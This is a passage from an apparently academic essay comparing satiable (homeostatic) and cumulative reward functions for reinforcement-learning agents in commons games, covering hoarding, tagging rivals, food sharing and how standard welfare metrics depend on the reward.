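Only the agent in the last row behaves as the argument for limited needs predicts. It leaves the apple because its only way to save food is to overeat. If the apple could be divided and p were 0.5, even this agent would do best by eating a third of it today, overeating slightly to avoid greater hunger later.

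Penalizing an agent for having too much energy in its body does little to limit how much it takes if it can store food elsewhere. In Yoshida and Man's grid simulation, an agent dies if its energy rises more than ten apples' worth above the set point, which limits what it can store as energy. A pantry would have no such limit, and the agent might want to fill it at the start with the roughly 30 apples it needs for 1,000 steps. That total is modest compared with an unlimited appetite, but it is six times what a five-apple patch contains.

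Uncertainty about the supply adds to the incentive. Suppose that food may fail for three days and that hunger accumulates. Without a store, the agent would be one, two and then three apples short, and the squared drive would add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. One stored apple, eaten on the first day, would reduce the sum to 5, a second to 1 and a third to 0, so the three apples would save 9, 4 and 1 points. If the chance of such a failure is 10%, the expected savings are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 points. An agent that loses nothing by storing food should keep all three apples, even though it will probably never need them. If it lost 0.2 points for each apple stored, for example because food spoils, it should keep only two. A designer can therefore limit hoarding without changing the reward function, by making stores small or perishable.

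Agents that can build up reserves don't always do so. *Building a minimal multi agent society*, a blog post, describes a simulation of four agents that lose one health point per step and carry food in a private inventory before they eat it. They can also steal a rival's whole inventory. The only reward is −1 for dying. When performance was declining during training, the agents tended to wait until their health had almost run out before rushing for food, and more of them died.

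The post could not explain this. One possible reason is that agents rewarded only for surviving gain nothing by eating early, as long as they eat in time. Food in this version regrew at the same rate no matter how much the agents took, so they had little reason to save it. The training runs were also unstable, and the post gives no figures for how much food the agents carried. The result suggests that training may produce agents that recklessly put off eating even where theory predicts careful hoarding, but it can't show how agents with stores would treat a resource that can die out.

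### Taking quickly and eating slowly

Pacing and hoarding are closely related because an agent can only spread a meal over time if the food stays safe. Toupo and colleagues study competition between planners, which pace themselves, and faster, impulsive foragers. The impulsive foragers get less out of each meal but reach food sooner.

The outcome depends on how scarce food is and how large the speed advantage is. Planners win if food is scarce and the speed advantage is small, while impulsive foragers win if food is plentiful and the advantage is large. If food is scarce and the advantage is large, either type can keep the other out.

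In one such case, an agent among its own kind finds food in 20% of steps. A lone planner among impulsive foragers finds it in only 2%, since the others get there first. With strongly diminishing returns (a = 0.15 in the formula given earlier), the lone planner gains 0.12 per step and the impulsive foragers each gain 0.17. In a population of planners, each planner gains 0.57 and a lone impulsive forager gains 0.33. These figures follow from the published equations. A planner therefore does well among other planners but does worse than the impulsive foragers when surrounded by them, even though each extra bite is worth much less to those foragers.

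The model assumes that agents that eat slowly also acquire food slowly, but this need not be true of a learning agent. If one agent among the impulsive foragers took food as fast as they did, kept it in a private store and ate it as slowly as a planner, it would gain 0.57 per step, more than three times as much as its neighbours.

Food in this part of the model does not run out, however much the foragers take. In a commons, fast taking would also reduce how much grows back, which would lower the gains of both fast and slow eaters. So the model explains why agents would race for food, but not how much damage the race would do.

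### When the rival may hoard

In the two-day example, the probability p represented the danger from rivals. But p depends on what the rivals decide, and they face the same choice.

Suppose that two sated agents share a patch with two apples left. Each will need one apple per day for the next three days. Apples that stay on the patch overnight double in number, up to four. If both agents hold back, the patch has four apples every morning, they eat two, and it doubles again. An agent that grabs both apples has food for two days but kills the patch. If both grab, they get one apple each. The table counts the days on which an agent goes hungry:

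| | Rival holds back | Rival grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds back | 0 | 3 |
| Agent grabs | 1 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, the agent does best by holding back too. In the terms used for social dilemmas, the agent has no motive to grab out of greed, but it does have one out of fear, because an agent that holds back while its rival grabs is hungry for all three days. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both agents would be content with restraint but may still grab because they don't trust each other.

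Over three days, an agent should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Over eleven days, a one-in-ten chance that the rival will hold back is enough, because a living patch is then worth much more than two stored apples. Limited needs therefore leave the agents with an easier problem than cumulative rewards do, since they need enough patience and enough confidence in each other but don't have to resist a temptation to take more.

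Independent learners may find it difficult to learn restraint. Early in training, their rivals act at random and often take the last apples by accident, so each agent learns to expect that any apples it leaves will be taken. All of them may then learn to grab apples before their rivals have had time to learn restraint. This is plausible given how such agents learn, and a simulation with private stores could test it directly.

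### Hunger and haste

The agents discussed so far had eaten enough but worried about having enough later. During a shortage, a satiable reward can make agents compete harder than a cumulative reward would.

With a squared drive and the body used in the earlier examples (an apple adds 0.1 units of energy and β is 100), an apple eaten at a deficit of d brings a reward of

100 × (d² − (d − 0.1)²) = 20d − 1

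The apple is worth 1 point at a deficit of 0.1, 9 points at 0.5 and 19 points at 1.0, where the agent starves. These values ignore the small amount of energy the agent burns during the step. A fixed reward would be the same, say 5 points, at every deficit.

Suppose a long walk or a struggle with a rival carries a penalty equivalent to 6 points per apple. The apple is never worth that penalty to the agent with the fixed reward. The homeostatic agent ignores the apple while nearly full but pursues it once its deficit exceeds 0.35. In a shortage, everyone's deficit rises at about the same time, so the whole group starts pursuing contested apples just when few are left.

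Hunger can give an agent a reason to wait. If an apple is worth more to an agent when it is hungrier, waiting raises the apple's value, because the agent gets hungrier until it eats. Suppose that an apple left alone becomes two, that the discount factor γ is 0.99 and that there is no other food. An agent with a fixed reward per apple should wait if this takes up to 68 steps. An agent with a squared drive, a deficit of 0.5 and an energy loss of 0.003 per step should wait up to about 95 steps, provided that it can't die.

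An agent with limited needs may still take too much if it can starve. If it starves at a deficit of 1.0 and its deficit is already 0.9, it has 33 steps left, and apples that take longer than that to regrow can't help it. An agent this close to starvation has to take the last apple, whatever that does to the patch. So does an agent that expects a rival to take the apple first.

Ritz, Ratke and colleagues, in *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied such pressure in a simulation of predators and prey. Prey reproduce only when no predator is within their view, so predators have to leave them alone for the stock to recover. A predator dies if it goes too long without a catch, and each catch extends its life by a fixed amount. The predators' reward is cumulative, at 10 points per catch, but the simulation is still relevant because they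 also have a bodily need that can become urgent.

Two predators trained with PPO could learn to preserve their prey when starvation was impossible or remote. In one demonstration they went through three stages. At first they could not hunt, then they hunted the prey to extinction, and finally they learned to keep about two prey alive until the end of the episode. They spent part of their time waiting and part moving fast. This sequence resembles that of the commons game, but here the prey recovered because the predators waited. In some experiments the predators could stun each other, but how often they did so was not significantly linked to how much prey was left.

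The researchers then varied the initial number of prey and how long a predator could survive without a catch. With two prey at the start, predators that could last a long time were the most successful at keeping a herd, while those that could last only a short time never kept one. Ritz and colleagues attribute this failure to an immediate fight for survival that made restraint impossible.

That explanation matches the calculation for the agent with 33 steps left, but their measure allows another. They count an episode as a success if between one and ten prey are alive at the end, and as a failure if the prey are extinct or at their full population of eleven. They take a full population as a sign that the predators can't hunt, and predators that starved before catching anything could leave one behind. A low success rate might therefore mean that hungry predators ate everything or that they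 never learned to eat.

Their group hunting experiments make the second possibility hard to dismiss. The predators were slower than their prey and shared the reward if they were close together when one made a catch. Shortening the initial survival time from 1,500 steps to 500 did not cause the greedy competition the researchers had expected. The slowest predators still made nearly all their catches together, but they failed in 88% to 96% of episodes, compared with 6% to 29% when they had more time, apparently because they died before they could learn to hunt. These runs also began with ten prey, so there was little scarcity at the start to cause competition.

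## Excluding rivals and sharing with them

Besides racing to collect a shared resource, agents in the commons game can drive rivals away with the beam, and agents in a few other simulations can give food to each other. An agent's gain from either action depends on how much it values one more unit of food, so a limited need for food should affect both.

### One armed agent among twelve

A sole owner has good reason to look after a resource, because nobody else can take the regrowth. Perolat and colleagues tested whether a learning agent could take sole ownership of part of a commons. They trained twelve agents on the large open map and let only one use the beam.

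The armed agent learned to control a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, kept them out with the beam and still collected more apples per episode than they did. Apples remained plentiful inside its territory, while the eleven unarmed agents usually exhausted the rest of the map. Keeping rivals away from the apples it left behind was enough for the armed agent to harvest with restraint, even though all twelve agents earned a reward for every apple.

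The researchers then gave all twelve agents a beam and trained them on four maps, three of which had walls around separate regions. On each map, they tracked the agent that had earned the most reward in the first 1,000 episodes.

| Map | Did the early leader keep its advantage? |
|---|---|
| One entrance per region | For a time, until the others caught up |
| One entrance per region, apples denser in one region | Yes, the others never caught up |
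| Two extra entrances per region | No lasting advantage |
| No walls | No lasting advantage |

Inequality rose where agents could easily exclude rivals. The first agent to learn to guard a single entrance could take most of the reward, and its lead became permanent if its region also regrew faster than the others.

A limited need should reduce an agent's interest in a large territory. An agent with the body from the earlier examples needs about 30 apples in 1,000 steps, and it gains nothing from a second region once the first can supply them. But the agent may still shut others out of a region that grows far more apples than it eats. Apples would then fill the region until no empty sites were left for regrowth, while the agents outside went hungry. Under a cumulative reward, the owner would at least harvest the surplus.

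### How to read the incentive to tag

Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, to find out whether an agent benefits from using its beam to tag others. These diagrams treat an agent's whole policy as a choice between two options, in this case tagging or not tagging. One curve shows the average return of a tagger and another that of a non-tagger, for each possible number of non-taggers among the other agents. A third curve shows the average return of the whole group.

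The invented numbers below show how this works for a group of four.

| Other agents that don't tag | Return from tagging | Return from not tagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 |

Each row holds the other three agents' behaviour fixed and gives the fourth agent's returns from tagging and not tagging. Tagging gives a higher return in every row, so it is the dominant choice, and self-interested agents all end up tagging and receive 4 each. If only two agents tagged, the taggers would receive 8 each and the non-taggers 5 each, an average of 6.5. If nobody tagged, everyone would receive only 2. Some tagging is therefore good for this group, but individual incentives lead to too much of it.

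Perolat and colleagues found this pattern after 3,000 training episodes. Tagging was the dominant strategy, so the only equilibrium had every agent tagging, but the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers. Beyond five non-taggers, each additional one raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers, probably because the remaining taggers faced one fewer rival that could tag them, while the non-taggers had one more competitor in the areas open to them.

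The incentives had been different early in training. After 500 episodes, each additional non-tagger lowered the returns of both taggers and non-taggers. The same rules can therefore produce different incentives as the agents' skills change, so a diagram from one stage of training is of little use for understanding the incentives at another.

The vertical axis of these diagrams shows returns under a cumulative reward. With a satiable reward, the curves for taggers and non-taggers should meet wherever both kinds of agent can stay sated, because neither would gain by switching.

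### What a tag is worth

The value of a single tag depends on four quantities:

value of a tag = u × s × v − c

Here u is the number of apples the rival would have taken during its time-out, s is the share of them that the tagger gets, v is the value of an extra apple to the tagger, and c is the reward the tagger loses by chasing and aiming.

If every agent can collect one apple in ten steps, a rival that sits out 25 steps misses 2.5 apples. A tagger that captures 40% of those gains one apple, but misses half an apple if the chase takes five steps. These rates are assumptions, since the 2017 paper doesn't report how fast individual agents harvested. The table also includes a hungry agent with the squared drive from the previous section. At a deficit of 0.3, an apple is worth 5 points to this agent.

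| Agent | u | s | v | c | Value of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, apples scarce | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed reward, apples plentiful | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Limited need, sated, supply secure | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited need, hungry | 2.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Limited need, sated, supply threatened | 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |

When apples are plentiful, tagging a rival gains the tagger no extra apples, because its own speed limits its harvest. It then loses half a point per tag, which is consistent with how the 2017 agents stopped using the beam until apples ran short.

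A sated agent with a secure supply gains nothing from the tag and loses nothing either, since it has no better use for the five steps. The reward therefore leaves it indifferent to firing, and a small penalty per shot would be enough to make it stop.

The hungry agent has the largest number in the table, but it should tag in the same situations as the agent with the fixed reward. Both gain a net half an apple, and hunger changes only how many points that half apple brings. A fixed penalty for firing would make the two agents behave differently. At one point per shot, the hungry agent would stop firing once its deficit fell below 0.15, whereas eating would never affect whether an agent with a fixed reward fired.

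In the last row, a sated agent depends on a single patch with three apples left, and a rival is about to strip it. If the patch dies and the agent finds no other food, its growing hunger lowers its discounted return by about 15 points (with γ at 0.99), or 5 for each of the three apples. In this row, s is the chance that the tag saves the patch. Because the rival will be back in 25 steps, the table uses an s of only 0.1, but the tag is still worth 1.5 points.

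Satiation even makes guarding easier. Keeping one rival away permanently takes a tag about every 30 steps, and an agent that needs an apple every 33 steps can do this with roughly one tag per apple. An agent with a fixed reward may have to give up some harvest to stand guard, but a sated agent has time to spare. An agent with limited needs still has a reason to protect its own apples, though it has none to take a rival's.

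The share s is usually smaller in a crowd. If one of twelve agents drops out and the other eleven divide its 2.5 apples evenly, each gets about 0.23. A five-step chase is then not worthwhile for the tagger, while the ten bystanders benefit without doing anything. Tagging is more worthwhile if the shot is quick, if the wide beam hits several rivals at once, or if the tagger holds a territory where it gets most of what the rival would have eaten.

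In Gathering, their two-player apple game, Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple took to reappear and how long a tagged player had to sit out. After 40 million training steps, players used the beam more often when apples were scarce and when time-outs were long. Scarcity raises s and long time-outs raise u, so both results fit the formula. Differences between the settings appeared early in training, and later changes in beam use were almost always increases. The players had fixed rewards, so the experiment confirms the effects of u and s but not that of v.

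Later versions of the commons change several of these quantities at once. According to *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a time-out in HarvestPatch lasts 50 steps, which doubles u. But the beam reaches only three squares, and agents must wait four steps between shots, so each hit probably takes longer. Tagging rates in different versions are therefore a poor guide to how aggressive the agents are.

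### When fewer tags help the stock

In Gathering, the group would be better off if satiable rewards led to less tagging, because removing a rival doesn't make the apples return any faster. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses a version of the game with about 120 apple sites and a 25-step delay, describes the effect of aggression as lost time and lower total welfare.

In the commons game, tagging also gave the apples time to recover, and a group trained without the tagging beam depleted them. Less tagging helps a group in this game only if its total need is already below what regrowth can supply. Otherwise, it weakens one of the few limits on the harvest.

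Time-outs may protect the stock poorly when agents have limited needs. The twelve skilled agents in the logistic example can each catch 6% of the stock per step, and without tagging they destroy it under either reward. If tagging keeps six of them out at any moment, the other six take 36% of the stock per step with a cumulative reward, and the stock settles at 10 out of a possible 100.

With a satiable reward, the outcome depends on what happens to an agent's body during a time-out. If its energy stays the same, six active agents need only six units per step and the stock settles at about 82. If it keeps falling, the agent comes back hungrier and makes up for the meals it missed. The six active agents then take two units each instead of one, and the group's harvest stays at 12 until the stock has dropped to about 33. Below that level they can no longer catch up, and the stock settles at 10,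 just as it did with a cumulative reward. (The calculation assumes that hungry agents can't die.)

A time-out reduces what an agent with cumulative rewards takes because it can't make up the lost harvesting time, but an agent that gets hungry may only postpone its meal. Experimenters who add hunger to the commons game therefore have to decide whether tagged agents keep burning energy during the time-out. That decision could affect the resource stock more than the reward formula does.

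### Handing food to a hungry partner

A sated agent in a commons leaves food for others by not harvesting it. Giving food away requires an action, and a satiable reward function doesn't reward that action just because the agent has enough.

Yoshida and Man studied such giving in trained agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), and they repeated and extended the experiments in a 2025 paper. The simplest experiment is the two-level energy game described earlier, in which one agent, the possessor, controls the food and its partner can only wait. The episode ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

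Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 training runs in each:

- The possessor senses only its own energy and has only its own drive.
- It can also see the partner's energy.
- It can't see the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive counts towards its own.
- It can see the partner's energy, and half of the partner's drive counts towards its own.

The third and fourth conditions use what they call homeostatic coupling. The possessor's drive becomes

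D = D(possessor) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5

Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the partner's energy. With coupling, they kept both agents fed, and episodes became long. Coupled possessors that could see the partner's energy passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it. Those that couldn't see it passed food often and gave the partner more than it needed. In a commons, giving away too much food in this way could lead to over-harvesting.

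The uncoupled possessor never had a true surplus to give away, because any step without a meal risks hunger in this game. Over the next step alone, the average penalty for passing the food is 10% of the difference between the two drive levels, or about 0.29. Relieving a hungry partner brings the possessor nothing without coupling and about 1.47 when the coupling weight w is 0.5. Any weight above 0.1 would make passing the food worthwhile. If both agents are hungry, the possessor still does better by eating first.

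The risk can't explain the result in the second simulation, a row of five squares with food at one end and the partner at the other. Each agent needs an apple only about every 33 steps. A round trip to feed the partner takes ten steps, and the possessor needs two more to feed itself at the food source. It could feed both agents and be idle most of the time, but it did not learn to help without coupling. Yoshida and Man found the same in an open field where both agents could move and an injured agent depended on the other for food.

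Survival times show that partners received little food without coupling. In a later version of the row experiment, possessors had to infer the partner's energy from an outward signal. Uncoupled pairs lasted between 295 and 368 steps on average, depending on how the possessor used the signal. A partner that starts at its set point and gets no food starves after 333 steps. With coupling and a trained ability to read the signal, pairs lasted between about 2,100 and 2,800 steps.

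Uncoupled possessors also had no reason to help their partners in order to keep the episode going. With a drive-reduction reward, a well-fed agent loses nothing when its partner dies and the episode stops. If agents had been rewarded for every step they survived, a possessor could have collected more reward by keeping its partner alive. Experimenters who want to measure generosity have to rule out this kind of self-interest.

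In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) removed it by letting the episode continue after the partner's death. The agent doesn't learn, but plans ahead with fixed rules and chooses the action that leads to the best predicted state of its own body. In a one-step task, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the partner starts with 0.20. Eating leaves the possessor at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19, while passing leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44. The possessor switches from eating to passing when the weight on the partner's distress reaches about 0.91.

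In a longer task, Sanyal's possessor had to fetch the food and carry it along a corridor. A weight of 0.25 was enough to make it help when living and moving used little energy, but when they used more, it did not help at any weight up to 1. The possessor also stopped helping if it received a false signal of its partner's energy. A concern for others built into the reward can therefore fail when food is hard to get.

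These experiments do not show that agents with limited needs are indifferent to others in general. Sanyal points out that without coupling, the partner's energy cannot affect his planner's decisions, so the negative result follows from the design. Yoshida and Man's agents could have learned to use information about their partner's energy, but in the first two simulations the partner couldn't reach the food by itself and had nothing to offer in return. In the open field, both agents could fetch food and either could rescue the other, but the researchers measured how long the pair survived, not how much food each left for the other. Neither study tests whether sated agents leave enough for rivals that can feed themselves.

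Coupling would also change the value of a tag. The hungry agent in the table gains 2.5 points by removing a rival. If the rival has the same deficit of 0.3, the 2.5 apples it misses are worth about 8.75 points to it. With w at 0.5, that loss lowers the tagger's reward by about 4.4 points, which is more than it gains, so it should not tag. If the rival is sated, the coupling hardly matters, because the rival loses little by sitting out.

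### A test that pays for sharing

Pihlakas's Food Sharing test is more direct. There is one food tile, which never runs out, and only one of the two agents can eat from it at a time. Each agent scores points for its own bites and for the other's. It loses points for hunger and for moving but not for overeating, so a full agent still gains from every bite. The table gives average scores per agent, with ranges across network designs and, for PPO, across two ways of training the pair.

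| Agent | Changing layout | Fixed layout |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 41.50 | 48.50 |
| Random | −87.45 | −87.55 |
| DQN | −87.34 to −81.79 | −37.65 to −5.50 |
| PPO | −90.08 to −88.87 | −91.59 to −3.64 |
| A2C | −89.35 to −88.99 | −93.39 to −93.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.35 | – |

With changing layouts, the trained agents did about as badly as random play. Scores near −90 probably mean both agents went hungry for most of the episode, as in Food Homeostasis. An agent that hogged the tile would have avoided hunger and earned points for its partner, so the average would have been well above −90.

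The best scores on the fixed layout may come from such hogging. Every bite earns points for both agents, so a pair in which one agent does all the eating scores lower than a pair that takes turns only because of the starving partner's hunger penalty. If that penalty is about 93 points, as the A2C scores suggest, the pair's average score falls from 48.50 to about 2. The best PPO and DQN pairs scored −3.64 and −5.50, so they may have learned to eat without learning to share, although a mixture of good and bad training runs could give the same averages.

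In a single trial, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than it would have if one agent had eaten constantly while the other starved, so both agents probably ate at times. The test can't show whether limited needs lead to sharing, because it rewards letting the other agent eat and doesn't make an agent stop eating once it is full. A version that penalized overeating and gave no points for cooperation would test whether an agent leaves the tile because it has had enough.

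### Whether owners with enough stop defending

Anthropologists and biologists have a theory that an owner lets others take some of its food when that food isn't worth defending. *A marginal model of tolerated theft* credits the idea to Blurton Jones. If each further portion is worth less to the owner, a hungry latecomer will eventually value the next one more than the owner does.

Under the squared drive, an owner with a deficit of 0.5 gets 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 points from five apples, in the order it eats them. Suppose a latecomer has the same deficit, and defending each apple carries a penalty of 4 points. The owner should defend only three apples, because the other two are worth a total of 4 points to it. They are worth 16 to the latecomer. With a fixed reward of 5 points per apple, the owner should defend all five.

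The model also predicts that tolerated theft is most likely with food packets of intermediate size and in small groups, and that the split will more often be unequal than equal. Size matters in the example because the owner would defend every apple if it had only one or two, while ten would be enough for both agents to fill up without a fight. But if the owner could store its last two apples for tomorrow, they might be worth defending too.

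*Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing* (2019) models two players who each need a minimum amount of food to be healthy. Sharing can benefit the giver in the long run by keeping the other player healthy, but generosity is worthwhile only when the amount of food is intermediate. If there isn't enough for two, the benefit disappears and the giver should keep as much as possible. The giver should also keep the larger share when there is so much food that the other player stays healthy on the smaller one.

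*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) provides the closest test with trained agents. In its Trading Game, four agents gather fruits and greens by day and return to a campfire at night to avoid a heavy penalty for darkness. At each step, an agent automatically eats 0.1 units of each food it carries, earning 1 point if it eats both foods and only 0.1 if it eats one. It also earns points for gathering fresh food, so its reward is satiable for eating but not for gathering.

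The limit on eating creates a surplus. An agent can eat at most 4.8 units of one food over a day and a night, which together last 48 steps. In one set of trials, patches of one food held six units and patches of the other held four. Early in training, agents with the abundant food often dropped large amounts of it and received nothing in return. They had no reason to keep food they would never eat. This is the study's best evidence that agents with enough food stop holding on to the rest.

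The agents became less generous once they had learned to trade. In the standard game, they formed pairs that stood one square apart, dropped half a unit each and then swapped places. Garbus and Pollack took control of individual agents and tried to cheat their partners by taking the partner's food without offering any or by snatching back their own offer. In all four trials where such pairs had formed, every partner protected its food, but outsiders managed to steal from seven of the eight pairs.

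Agents gained little from eating the food. Losing half a unit lowered an agent's reward by about 0.5 points, while a completed exchange raised it by about 4.5. Agents probably guarded their offers because once they gave food away for free, they could no longer use it to get something back from a partner. An owner with a limited appetite can therefore still value its surplus if others will trade for it.

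A different arrangement emerged in a fifth trial, where one agent had a patch of greens to itself and two others shared a patch of fruits. The agent with the greens dropped some for one of the two, then traded with the other while the first went to collect them. When the researchers prevented this gift, the agent that would have received it got in the way of the trade and grabbed a fruit.

Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft. The agent did give up food to avoid something worse, but it did so to keep an exchange from being disturbed. Similar behaviour appeared in three of the ten trials with unequal patches. The game has no beam, fighting or other way to defend food by force, so agents could only pick their food up again, keep their distance or refuse to trade. An agent with a weapon and more food than it can eat might behave differently, especially if it can't trade its surplus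 and defending it takes time or energy.

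## Comparing the two designs in the same simulation

To test satiable rewards directly, researchers would train two groups of agents in the same commons and change only the reward. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this, although a little-known thesis or workshop paper may have. A few studies come close, and their gaps show what a fair comparison would have to control.

### The nearest comparisons

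The closest is a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Palak (2026), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem*, trained sheep and wolves on a grid where sheep eat grass, wolves eat sheep and both need water. An animal dies when its energy or water runs out. With a survival reward, it earns one point per step. With a homeostatic reward, it earns f(energy) + f(water) per step, where x is the level of energy or water and

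f(x) = 2(x/0.8) − (x/0.8)² up to a level of 0.8, and 1 above it

For levels up to 0.8, the function can also be written as f(x) = 1 − (1 − x/0.8)². An animal with enough energy and water earns 2 points per step, and a shortfall in either reduces this by the square of the shortfall, measured as a fraction of 0.8. So the homeostatic reward is a survival reward with a penalty for hunger and thirst.

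Palak trained five models with each reward, saved them at several points in training and ran each saved model five times, for 4,000 steps or until either species died out. The homeostatic models tended to reach stable coexistence sooner, but chance could explain the difference. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the reward had no effect, was 0.083 by the main criterion for success and 0.38 by an alternative one.

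Even a clear difference in results between the two rewards would show little about greed, because neither reward increases with each unit eaten, and a grazed patch of grass regrows at a fixed rate no matter how much grass is left. Palak also compared how long both species survived under each reward, but not how much they ate. The wolves can wipe out the sheep, so a version that rewarded some wolves for every sheep they ate would be much closer to a direct comparison of satiable and cumulative rewards.

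Das (2023), in *Several Consequences of Optimality*, compares agents that want the best possible result with agents content with less. Each of 25 agents repeatedly packs a sack with items from the same list of ten, searching for the most valuable load that fits. Each item has a value and a weight, and uses up an amount of a shared resource equal to its weight. Agents that held out for the best load used 30% more of the resource than agents content with 90% of its value. Lowering the standard to 80% reduced resource use only slightly more.

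Das argues that the best load is the same for every agent, while loads that are merely good differ between agents and so spread demand over more resources. If so, much of the saving comes from this variety rather than from agents having had enough. The 90% threshold also applies to the value of a load, not to the amount an agent has already used. The resources in this model don't regrow, and the agents find their loads with a genetic algorithm, a search method that mimics evolution, instead of learning from rewards in a shared world.

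In *Melting Pot Cohort 68*, a project for a course on AI alignment, Parreño, Francis and colleagues (2024) changed the reward in a real commons game. They gave "Farmer" agents a small extra reward for having apples in view, hoping that the agents would let patches regrow. The Farmers' returns were close to those of ordinary agents, but their orchards died more often. The researchers considered the result inconclusive because the extra reward was so small. They also had only four weeks for the project and thought that their agents might be poorly trained in general. The extra reward was itself cumulative, since an agent could always gain more by seeing more apples.

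Other altered rewards limit the harvest for different reasons. Hughes and colleagues trained agents that dislike inequality, but these agents have no reason to stop if everyone else is eating just as much. In their AI Safety Camp work on shared resources, Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski describe a model by Zhu and Kirley in which agents value both their own wealth and the state of the resource. Unlike satiable agents, which hold back because they are full, these agents hold back because the stock is low.

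Pihlakas's test suite includes both kinds of reward, but in separate tests that also differ in other ways. Outside reinforcement learning, *Behaviour in commons dilemmas*, by Jager, Janssen and colleagues, placed sixteen agents in one simulated world and compared rational optimisers with agents that also rely on habit, imitation and social comparison. It therefore compares ways of deciding rather than limited and unlimited needs. *A framework for agent based models* treats human needs as satiable and compares this approach with classical utility models, so it could be a starting point for a simulation without learning agents.

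### Four measures that depend on the reward

A study that trained both designs would probably report the four measures that Perolat and colleagues introduced for the commons game. For N agents in an episode of T steps, where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i, the formulas are:

- efficiency = ΣRᵢ / T
- equality = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × ΣRᵢ)
- sustainability = the average of tᵢ over all agents, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward
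- peace = (NT − the number of steps that agents spend in time-outs) / T

Researchers then average each measure over many episodes. The first three measures depend on rewards, so a different reward function changes their scores even if the agents behave identically.

Suppose two agents with the body from the earlier examples start hungry, with energy at −0.5. In a ten-step episode, agent A eats one apple per step for the first five steps and then rests, while agent B eats one in every step. The table gives their scores for this episode under four of the reward formulas. The figures are calculations, not training results.

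| | Fixed | Capped at 3 | Homeostatic, two-sided | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward of A (5 apples) | 5 | 3 | 24.9 | 10 |
| Total reward of B (10 apples) | 10 | 3 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Efficiency | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Equality | 0.83 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Sustainability | 4.25 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Peace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agents eat the same 15 apples at the same times in every column. But B receives more reward than the other agent under the fixed reward, less under the homeostatic reward, and the same amount under the other two. A reader comparing the columns might conclude that the survival reward made the group more patient, when it is only given in more steps.

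Efficiency becomes almost meaningless for a homeostatic reward over a long episode. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel out, and only the first and last affect the total. An agent that starts and ends at its set point therefore scores zero, whether it was comfortable throughout or spent most of the episode starving.

Equality can even fall outside its normal range of 0 to 1. If one agent's rewards add up to 10 and another's to −8, the formula gives −3.5. With the survival reward, agents that live through all 1,000 steps score about 500 on sustainability no matter when they eat or how many apples they leave.

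Rewards can distort these measures even when every apple gives the same reward. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a version of HarvestPatch in which hitting a rival with the beam takes 50 points from the rival and 1 from the shooter. If efficiency includes these penalties, one hit lowers it as much as leaving 51 apples uneaten.

A study with more than one reward therefore has to state which one its formulas use. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, for example, agents learn from a predicted reward instead of one point per apple. A program estimates this reward after comparing whole episodes by a measure such as efficiency. In one version, the program learned to give less for an apple with no neighbours than for one with four. The efficiency of these agents can be compared with that of ordinary agents only if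 it is calculated from apples rather than predicted rewards.

Peace isn't calculated from rewards, but its scale differs between the two papers. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* divides the number of active steps by NT, while Perolat and colleagues divide by T. With twelve agents, half of them in time-out, peace is 0.5 in the first paper and 6 in the second.

### What to count instead

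The simplest remedy is to record what the agents do and what happens to the apples, separately from any reward. The following measures mean the same for every reward function:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Units consumed | apples eaten by the whole group, divided by T |
| Stock | apples left on the map at fixed times, and the number of dead patches |
| Time with needs met | share of all agents' steps with an energy deficit of at most one apple |
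| Tags per step | hits with the beam, divided by the steps that agents spend in play |

Units and rewards are easy to track separately. In the language-model harvest game by Guo and colleagues, the program shows an agent at each step how many apples it has eaten and, separately, how many points it earned from them. One agent had eaten five apples and earned 3.2 points from them.

The stock should be counted more than once per episode, because agents may behave differently near the end. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) points out that even an agent without rivals has an incentive to take a patch's last apple when the episode is nearly over. A cumulative agent that can tell how late it is may strip the map in the final steps, while a sated one has no reason to. A count at the end would then exaggerate how much the satiable reward protects the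 stock. Counting every 100 steps avoids this, as does ending episodes at random times.

Researchers also have to measure the stock directly instead of inferring it from rewards. Parreño and colleagues classified an orchard as dead if rewards had not increased for 50 steps, but that rule could mistake a sated group for a dead orchard. In Yoshida and Man's open-space simulation, one apple covers 100 steps of energy loss, so agents that eat at about the same time might all stop eating for more than 50 steps while the trees are still healthy. Parreño and colleagues recommended counting dead patches in future work, because agents in an orchard with no new rewards might be letting it regrow.

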